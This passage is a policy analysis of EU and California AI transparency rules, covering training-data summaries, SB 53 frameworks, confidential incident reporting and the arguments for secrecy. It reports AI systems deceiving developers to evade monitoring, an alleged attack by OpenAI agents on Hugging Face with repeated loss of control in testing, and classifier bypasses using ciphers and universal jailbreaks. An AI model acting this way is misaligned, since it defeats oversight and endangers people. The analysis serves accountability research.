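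### Grading the summaries

The main study of compliance is Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They turned the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer had given a contact address, and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. They gave more weight to important questions and combined the scores into two grades, transparency and usefulness. Transparency measures how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and usefulness measures whether readers can find, understand and act on it.

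In January 2026, researchers found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and graded the five documents they did find. Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last, with 33% and 25%, for a file that resembled the template but did not have its title. Microsoft answered one question about its data by writing that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

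In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same three researchers argued that well-funded companies should be able to do what small open-source teams had done. That is fair for most of the form but less convincing for the list of domains, because Blankvoort and colleagues marked the usefulness of the crawling section as not applicable for both Apertus and SmolLM, a small open model from Hugging Face.

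Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's authors work, had found 39 by early August. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), none of the developers had named the specific websites they crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl had not given the version. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

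*GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running list of grades for training data summaries, covered 80 summaries by early December. The summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Fable 5.1's has a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's has a C+ and a C. The French developer Pleias has an A+ for both.

The researchers also list 46 models that they believe need a summary but for which they could not find one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2. They found no summary for the IBM models even though IBM topped the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The list is preliminary, and some of the models may not need their own summary. Euractiv reported that missing summaries were one reason for the Commission's copyright requests in August.

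The grades are not legal findings. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers that went beyond the minimum. One of them scored each document and another checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than two people scoring independently. A summary can also get a high grade while disclosing little. Bria AI got an A for the usefulness of its summary of Bria 3.2, an image model trained only on licensed data, which developers have to say very little about. The missing domain names are better evidence of poor compliance than the grades, because anyone can check the documents for them.

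### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has required its own public summaries since 1 January 2026. As explained in Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have made available to the public since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, went through the twelve topics it must cover:

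1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the purpose of the system
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
4. the types of data
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright or other intellectual property protection
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
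9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

California requires developers to answer some direct questions that are not in the EU template, particularly whether the datasets contain any copyrighted material or personal information. Its requirements also apply to older systems sooner, since the EU's deadline for those is August 2027. But a Californian summary need not list domains or name crawlers. The phrase "sources or owners" could in principle mean a long list of names, but the term "high-level" encourages a short answer.

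The trade publication PYMNTS found that early disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described training data in general terms, without detailing specific datasets. OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems under a few broad headings, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. It said its data collection began around 2018, five years after the start of the crawling period it gave for GPT-6 Astra in Europe. Even a commentator broadly sympathetic to AI companies on copyright wrote in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's document clearly missed the spirit of the law.

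AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, whereas the AI Act has its own fines for a missing or inadequate summary. xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court, but the law remains in force.

### Contents without reasons

Both laws rest on the idea that people can hold developers to account if they know what is in the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the requirements partly to academics who campaigned for a kind of nutrition label for AI.

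Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detailed lists of training data might not make developers much more accountable, because knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest the choice. His main example is web crawling. Outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover new pages or decide which to collect first, and earlier research on crawlers found that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Developers also make many of these decisions as they go along and later describe them as an orderly process, which hides the alternatives.

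The counterargument is that a list gives outsiders a starting point. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on one of their drawings. The illustrator can't learn this from a summary, but may find a source and a time period to check.

A good list would also help with Orr's own example. With 200,000 domain names, a researcher could count how many belonged to English-language institutions, compare the result with the wider web, and see whether the crawl had the bias he describes, all without the company's explanation. An explanation without a list would be much harder to test, because outsiders could not compare even a sensible account of the developer's choices with the results.

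Orr is still right that a list leaves things out. It cannot show which sources a developer rejected, or why its filters removed some pages and kept others. The closest thing to a required explanation is the short answer on data selection in the Model Documentation Form, and only the AI Office can read that answer.

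## California's split between published and confidential reports

California's second disclosure law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), covers the dangers of frontier models and requires little disclosure of what went into them. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to publish a report on each new model, and the largest developers must also publish their safety policies. Developers report serious incidents and some of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the public has no right to see those reports.

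### Which models and which dangers

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk, so the developer in the earlier example, whose model took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would have no duties under SB 53. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

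The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
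- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 does not require developers to disclose architecture, parameter count, training compute or training data to anyone, so Cal OES receives no compute figure to show whether a model is over the threshold. The Legislature seems to have seen this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a particular company.

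### What developers publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

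The company must also comply with its own framework. This is the most important difference from the voluntary safety policies developers published before, because the Attorney General can now sue a company for breaking its own rules. But the company still writes those rules, and a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of the September 2025 version that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

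Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

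SB 53 requires these summaries for each such release, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires them only under certain conditions. But the summaries need not include the evaluation methods, so other scientists may be unable to repeat the tests.

### Redactions

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

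SB 53 does not require developers to send the unredacted text to Cal OES, and no official is responsible for routinely checking whether a redaction was necessary. The Attorney General could demand the text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to open one.

The rule also has no effect on details that a developer never wrote down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its main document under SB 53, has no marked redactions and is general enough not to need them. For example, OpenAI wrote that it encrypts its weights, limits the rate of access to them and may log who gets access, but it gave no figures. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a company has withheld.

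### What goes to the state in confidence

A critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights could therefore go unreported if nobody was hurt.

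The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, within 24 hours the developer must notify an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default is every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing.

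| Document | Who provides it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review, changes published within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
| Summary of risk assessments for a release | Large developers | The public | By release |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days |
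| Notice of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority | Within 24 hours |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule |
| Anonymised report on incidents | Cal OES | The Legislature and the Governor | Yearly from 2027 |

The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request documents held by the state. The exemption also covers reports that employees responsible for these risks make to the Attorney General under the law's whistleblower protections. It has no public-interest test like the one in EU access law.

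California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access to official records. SB 53 justifies its limits on the grounds that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is easy to accept for a report on an attack still in progress, but the exemption has no end date, and the reason is harder to accept for every summary of a routine assessment years later.

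The internal-use summaries are the most tightly restricted. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision that lets it share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies does not mention the summaries. The yearly report does not have to cover them either, because it deals only with critical safety incidents. It presents those in anonymised and aggregated form and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. With so few companies over the threshold, Cal OES may have trouble writing an informative report without making it obvious which company had the incident.

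### How internal assessments became confidential

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and their final report came out in June 2025. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to his bill, SB 53, that would make the largest companies disclose their safety practices publicly.

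Some later amendments strengthened the bill, such as the committee amendments described in an earlier California State Assembly analysis, which added capability thresholds to what developers had to disclose. Other amendments reduced what the public would learn. A California Legislature analysis lists one that removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers would instead give Cal OES confidential summaries.

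According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, another late change replaced the Attorney General's proposed rulemaking power with recommendations from the Department of Technology, so the Legislature has to pass a new law to change a definition. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

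Under the amendment on internal use, a company's published framework must still describe how it assesses and manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but the results go only to Cal OES. Outsiders can read what the company promised to do but can't compare it with the results. For a released model, they can at least read a summary of the assessment.

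### The frameworks of the first year

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sorts models into capability tiers. The company already had a more detailed document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that set out what it would do if a model became dangerous.

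In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that Anthropic's new framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety promises. In Gallagher's account, this leaves Anthropic legally bound only to vague commitments, while its detailed ones are voluntary. SB 53 predictably has this effect, because the Attorney General could sue over each specific promise in a framework.

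OpenAI published its own compliance document in May 2026. The company says it will keep using its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document is OpenAI's complete frontier AI framework for California, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a safety and security framework, the fuller version of which goes to the AI Office.

This is probably lawful, because SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject without specifying how much detail to give. But it suggests that a company can meet California's publication requirement with a document that mainly states principles.

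### Comparing companies with their promises

Outsiders could still use the published promises, and the first public allegation under the law came within six weeks of it taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

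Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI defended itself by saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said this model lacked that autonomy. The company admitted that its wording was ambiguous, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

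Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. That seems the better argument, because a company is hardly bound by its own rule if it can decide what the rule means after releasing a model. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use.

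A second allegation concerned the new document. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the Midas Project had counted at least three breaches during the year. OpenAI's framework rates a model's risk in tiers from one to three, but the company had not published a tier for any major model released since May (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra). It had published ratings under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

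OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. Its framework gives it some room for that position:

- It commits the company to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".
- It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, and describes most of those for loss of control as exploratory.
- It does not expressly promise to publish the tier of each model.

The missing tiers are therefore weaker evidence of a breach than they first appear, but the missing assessment is more serious. OpenAI wrote in the same framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires the transparency report for a new model to summarize any such assessment of catastrophic risk, including its results. If OpenAI made the assessment, it should have published a summary, and if it never made one, it may have broken its own framework. The company could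 answer that other parts of its system cards, such as tests for deception, amount to a summary.

The tiers may also be in a document that the public cannot see. OpenAI's framework treats the transparency report that California requires as the same as the model report that developers send to the EU's AI Office. If OpenAI put its tiers only in the version for the AI Office, European officials could see that the tiers existed, but Californians could not.

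The Midas Project has found similar problems at other companies. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones that confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspected that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but Google hadn't published enough information to tell.

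An xAI case from August 2025, before the law took effect, was much simpler. The company had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, and a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Readers could disagree with that, but they could see the conflict without access to the company's files. A published number makes a promise much easier to check than a phrase such as "where appropriate".

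### Enforcement and what the state has found out

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticised the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first year has largely matched that expectation, since a non-profit made the main allegations after reading public documents. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

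Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's September claims and counted three violations, OpenAI would owe no more than $3 million. Gallagher put the company's value at $730 billion.

The confidential reports have not yet produced a public record, because the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said it did not consider the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

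More information about that attack emerged when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

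The complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to investigators' subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. If these allegations are accurate, an authority with legal powers received little more than a member of the public could have found, and the public learned the figure of 80 from a court filing rather than a disclosure report.

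### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, makes a similar split. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office will also assess developers and issue a yearly report, so New York will have a dedicated AI supervisor, whereas California gave the work to an emergency agency.

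Illinois followed the same general model in SB 315 but also required companies to hire outside auditors. These auditors can check a company's conduct against its framework without making the evidence public.

### Proposals to change the law

By the summer of 2026, there was broad agreement that SB 53 was too narrow. In August, OpenAI itself called for amendments to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

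On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 (Ziosi 2026). The guide describes the law as a way of generating evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify their claims. The guide argues that California's early decisions, especially about how detailed it expects frameworks to be and how it sorts incident reports, will shape the results for years. It also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the system for evaluating models.

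The disputes over OpenAI's wording support the paper's emphasis on detail. A framework with specific tests and thresholds would give officials and outsiders something definite to verify, but SB 53 does not expressly empower Cal OES to demand one. Some contributors now have a direct interest in the outcome. One member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

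The state's own recommendations followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and make companies report more kinds of safety incident. The recommendations also call for transparency into automated AI research, including recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

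Independent testing would address ARI's main criticism, because enforcement would depend less on outsiders noticing a gap in a system card. The effect on public knowledge is less certain. If the Legislature widened the definition of an incident but kept the Public Records Act exemption, the additional reports would go to Cal OES, and the public would have to rely on its anonymised yearly totals.

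## Reasons for keeping model details confidential

The EU and California let developers keep some details from the public, mainly to protect trade secrets and security. Two other arguments for confidentiality are that publication could speed up the race between AI developers, and that companies admit more failures when they can do so in private. The strength of all four arguments depends on whether the detail is, for example, a parameter count, the questions in a test of biological risk or a known flaw in a safeguard.

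### Trade secrets

The argument from trade secrets has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some details of a model are valuable to its developer because rivals do not know them.
2. Publication would destroy that value.
3. An authority can examine the details without publishing them.
4. Therefore, developers should disclose them only to the authority.

California and federal law both treat information as a trade secret if secrecy makes it valuable and its owner has protected it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Information that is common knowledge in the industry doesn't qualify, however carefully one company guards it.

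A general description is also harder to protect as a trade secret than a specific method. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a developer that has found a better rule for filtering training data. The developer could tell the public that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

### Monsanto's safety data

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government may publish trade secrets that a company has given to a regulator. Pesticide makers had to send health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell a product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to disclose most such data publicly and to use it when assessing rivals' products. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment,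 which requires the government to compensate owners if it takes their private property for public use.

The Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could expect under the law when it submitted the data.

| Date of submission | The law at the time | Is disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise to keep safety data secret | No |
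| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA had to keep trade secrets confidential if the company had marked them | It can be |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most safety data | No |

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on the oldest data because she thought publishing it would take Monsanto's property. Even for data from the middle period, the majority let Monsanto seek compensation but not block disclosure.

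The ruling makes the trade secrets argument fairly weak against a new American law requiring publication. A legislature can generally make publication a condition of selling a product if it gives clear notice and has a legitimate reason. The lower court had seen no use in publishing the data because the EPA already checked each pesticide and approved its label, which is much the same argument that defenders of regulator-only disclosure make today. The Supreme Court let Congress decide how much disclosure to require, and added that publication could be "an effective check on the decisionmaking processes of EPA".

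Congress had also limited the commercial damage. For ten years, a rival needed permission to use the data on a new active ingredient to support its own application. To use most other recent data, it had to offer compensation until 15 years after the original submission. This is a serious objection to the second premise, because data protected this way can keep some of its value after publication.

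The EPA could protect a pesticide maker's data because rivals needed the agency's approval, and it could refuse to consider data that belonged to someone else. AI developers do not need approval to train a model with a method they have read about, so the trade secrets argument is stronger for training methods than it was for pesticide data, though a company must still identify a real secret.

### xAI v. Bonta

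xAI had trouble with that requirement when it challenged AB 2013, California's law on public summaries of training data. The company sued Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General, on 29 December 2025. In its complaint, quoted by Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI said that its datasets were valuable "precisely because they are not public". The next day it published a short summary that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more.

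On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied on generalities and hypothetical examples. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. It had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

xAI has a better argument about timing. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the law existed, and a company cannot withdraw from a market it was in three years ago. Under the reasoning in Monsanto, that lack of notice matters. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was in its infancy when xAI made its investments, so the company could not reasonably have assumed that disclosure rules would never come.

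xAI came closer to winning on its free speech claim. American courts treat a duty to publish information as compelled speech, and the outcome often depends on which of three standards they apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts rarely uphold laws under the strictest standard but uphold most disclosure laws under the most lenient one, which covers factual and uncontroversial statements about products. Bernal applied the middle standard, under which courts consider whether a law requires more than its purpose needs. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim.

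The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 temporarily, so a decision may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The reasoning could still affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify existing transparency laws and prevent new ones. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief on the other side, which argues for a relaxed standard for laws that require companies to provide accurate information about their products.

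Bernal concerned a duty to inform the public directly, which it distinguished from a duty to report to the government. Legislators may conclude that requiring confidential reports is safer in court, whether or not secrecy serves the public better. Such a requirement still might not survive a challenge, since the Ninth Circuit in 2024 blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated politically contested content.

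Developers can also have reasons for secrecy that trade secrets law was not meant to protect. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive to reveal little about their training data. A list of training data sources could help both rivals and plaintiffs, and outsiders cannot tell which a company is worried about.

### Misuse

The argument from misuse is about harm to the public instead of harm to the developer:

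1. Some information about a model would help an attacker do serious damage.
2. Attackers can read anything a developer publishes.
3. Officials can act on the information without publishing it.
4. Therefore, developers should give it only to officials.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the kind of information:

- A result is a finding, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, or the fact that testers got past a filter.
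- A method is how the developer obtained the result or built the safeguard. It includes the test questions, the marking rules and the design of the filter.
- A vulnerability is a specific weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a form of words that reliably gets past the filter.

The case for secrecy is clearest for vulnerabilities, because an attacker who learns the details only has to copy the attack. Evaluation results help an attacker very little. They might show which model is worth attacking, but developers already publish many such scores in their system cards.

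The risk of publishing methods varies more. The marking rules for a biology test may be harmless, while a question about how to fix a failed step in growing a dangerous virus could itself give useful information to someone trying to grow it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that details of safeguards could help both human adversaries and misaligned models evade them. The risk from misaligned models is specific to AI. Developers train models on public text, so a published description of a monitoring system could end up in the training data of a model that the system is meant to watch.

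OpenAI and Anthropic drew roughly this line over the weaknesses they found in internet cryptography, when they published only the result.

Private testing has led companies to repair flaws in their safeguards, although secrecy can also let a flaw persist. Attackers may find it anyway, other developers with similar safeguards do not learn to look for it, and the company is under less pressure to repair it. As an example of testing that led to repairs, Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the models that detect dangerous requests and answers. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including disguising requests in ciphers and "universal jailbreaks" that work on many different requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

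This supports confidentiality while a company is fixing a flaw. Once the flaw is fixed, publishing the details would help others avoid the same mistake and would be much less useful to an attacker. If the model's weights can be downloaded, however, the developer cannot repair the copies that people already have, so the case for secrecy could last for years.

### Competition

The argument from competition has a private version and a public one. The private version is that disclosure would cost the developer its lead, which is the trade secrets argument again. The public version is more ambitious:

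1. Details of compute and methods show rivals what a developer is doing and what works.
2. Rivals will copy it or speed up their own work.
3. A faster race leaves less time to make models safe.
4. Therefore, developers should disclose these details only to an authority.

Charnock and colleagues give the example of a company that moves a large share of its computing power to internal work. If the company published this, competitors might feel they had to accelerate their own automated research. Publishing it could also reveal a new training run long before release. These effects are plausible, but Charnock and colleagues present them as possibilities and do not measure them.

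Rivals may already know a lot about a company's models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and xAI acknowledged that companies' datasets overlap. Engineers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because competition for engineers is fierce, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. These lawsuits are weak evidence of how much leaks. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff.

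Developers also publish news that seems at least as likely to provoke a race as a parameter count. Anthropic, for example, revealed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview.

A defender of secrecy could answer that rivals know the general approach but not the exact recipe, and that seemingly harmless numbers can be combined. Suppose the developer in the earlier example published its training compute, 2.4 × 10^25 operations, and gave its parameter count as between 500 billion and 1 trillion. A rival could use the same rule of thumb to estimate the amount of training data:

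tokens ≈ compute / (6 × parameters)

The rival would estimate that the developer trained the model on between 4 and 8 trillion tokens. With the exact count of 640 billion parameters, it could narrow the estimate to about 6.3 trillion. It would then know that the developer used about ten tokens per parameter, and so how the developer chose to divide its budget between a larger model and more data.

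But that decision becomes less valuable as newer models appear. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing some details after a short delay, and giving compute figures in summarised or normalised form, for example relative to an earlier level. If even that could intensify a race, they suggest sending the figures to regulators or to outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. A delay would address most of the concern about racing. Secrecy may also make a race worse, because a company that cannot see how far ahead its rivals are might overestimate their lead.

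### Candour and the aviation reporting system

Developers know about failures that nobody else can see, which leads to a different argument:

1. Outsiders often learn of a failure only if someone inside the company reports it.
2. People report less if they expect embarrassment, lawsuits or punishment.
3. Confidentiality reduces those costs.
4. Therefore, confidential reporting brings more failures to the attention of people who can act on them.

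The best-known precedent is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

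The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect safety reports but recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to run the system, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent in more than 2.3 million reports since April 1976, and now generally send more than 10,000 a month. A NASA analyst removes details that could identify the reporter. NASA has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports.

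The FAA (2021) promises not to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes or accidents. It may also waive the penalty for a person who filed a report if it discovers their violation in another way. The conditions NASA lists include that the violation was inadvertent and that the FAA had not found the person guilty of another in the previous five years.

The public can also read many of the reports in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, which contains the reporters' own accounts with identifying details removed. Researchers use it to study problems such as fatigue and runway incursions. NASA does not verify the reports, so the number of reports on a problem is a poor measure of how often it occurs.

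The volume of reports the system receives is evidence that the protections work, but not proof. Nobody knows how many reports the same pilots would have filed without confidentiality, and the chance of avoiding a penalty also gives them a reason to file.

The comparison with AI companies is weaker in several ways. The aviation system protects individuals among a very large workforce, so removing a name usually hides the reporter. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed report might identify its source even without a name. In the EU, the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines, a combination the FAA wanted to avoid. California separates these roles more clearly, but Cal OES may pass incident reports to other state agencies, so a developer cannot be sure its report will have no legal consequences.

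The aviation system also excludes accidents. If someone reports one, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached. Most of the critical safety incidents in SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which makes them closer to accidents than to near misses, so the precedent gives little support for keeping reports on them confidential indefinitely. It would be a better model for minor failures that SB 53 does not require companies to report, such as an AI agent that tried to get around a restriction and failed.

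A supporter of confidentiality could fairly reply that some candour is better than none, and that a company is likely to describe a failure more fully to an official than to a journalist. But confidentiality alone does not produce frank answers. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoena largely with public material. The aviation system does get frank reports, and NASA publishes many of them, because the system promises to protect the person who reported, not to hide what happened.

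### Parameter counts, test questions and flaws

The four arguments give quite different answers for the three details.

| Argument | Parameter count | Questions in a biological-risk test | Known flaw in a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Possible, but hard to show after release | Possible, if the developer wrote the test | Weak |
| Misuse | Does not apply | Strong for hazardous questions | Strong until repaired |
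| Competition | Weak after release | Weak | Weak |
| Candour | Does not apply | Does not apply | Strong for the reporter's identity |

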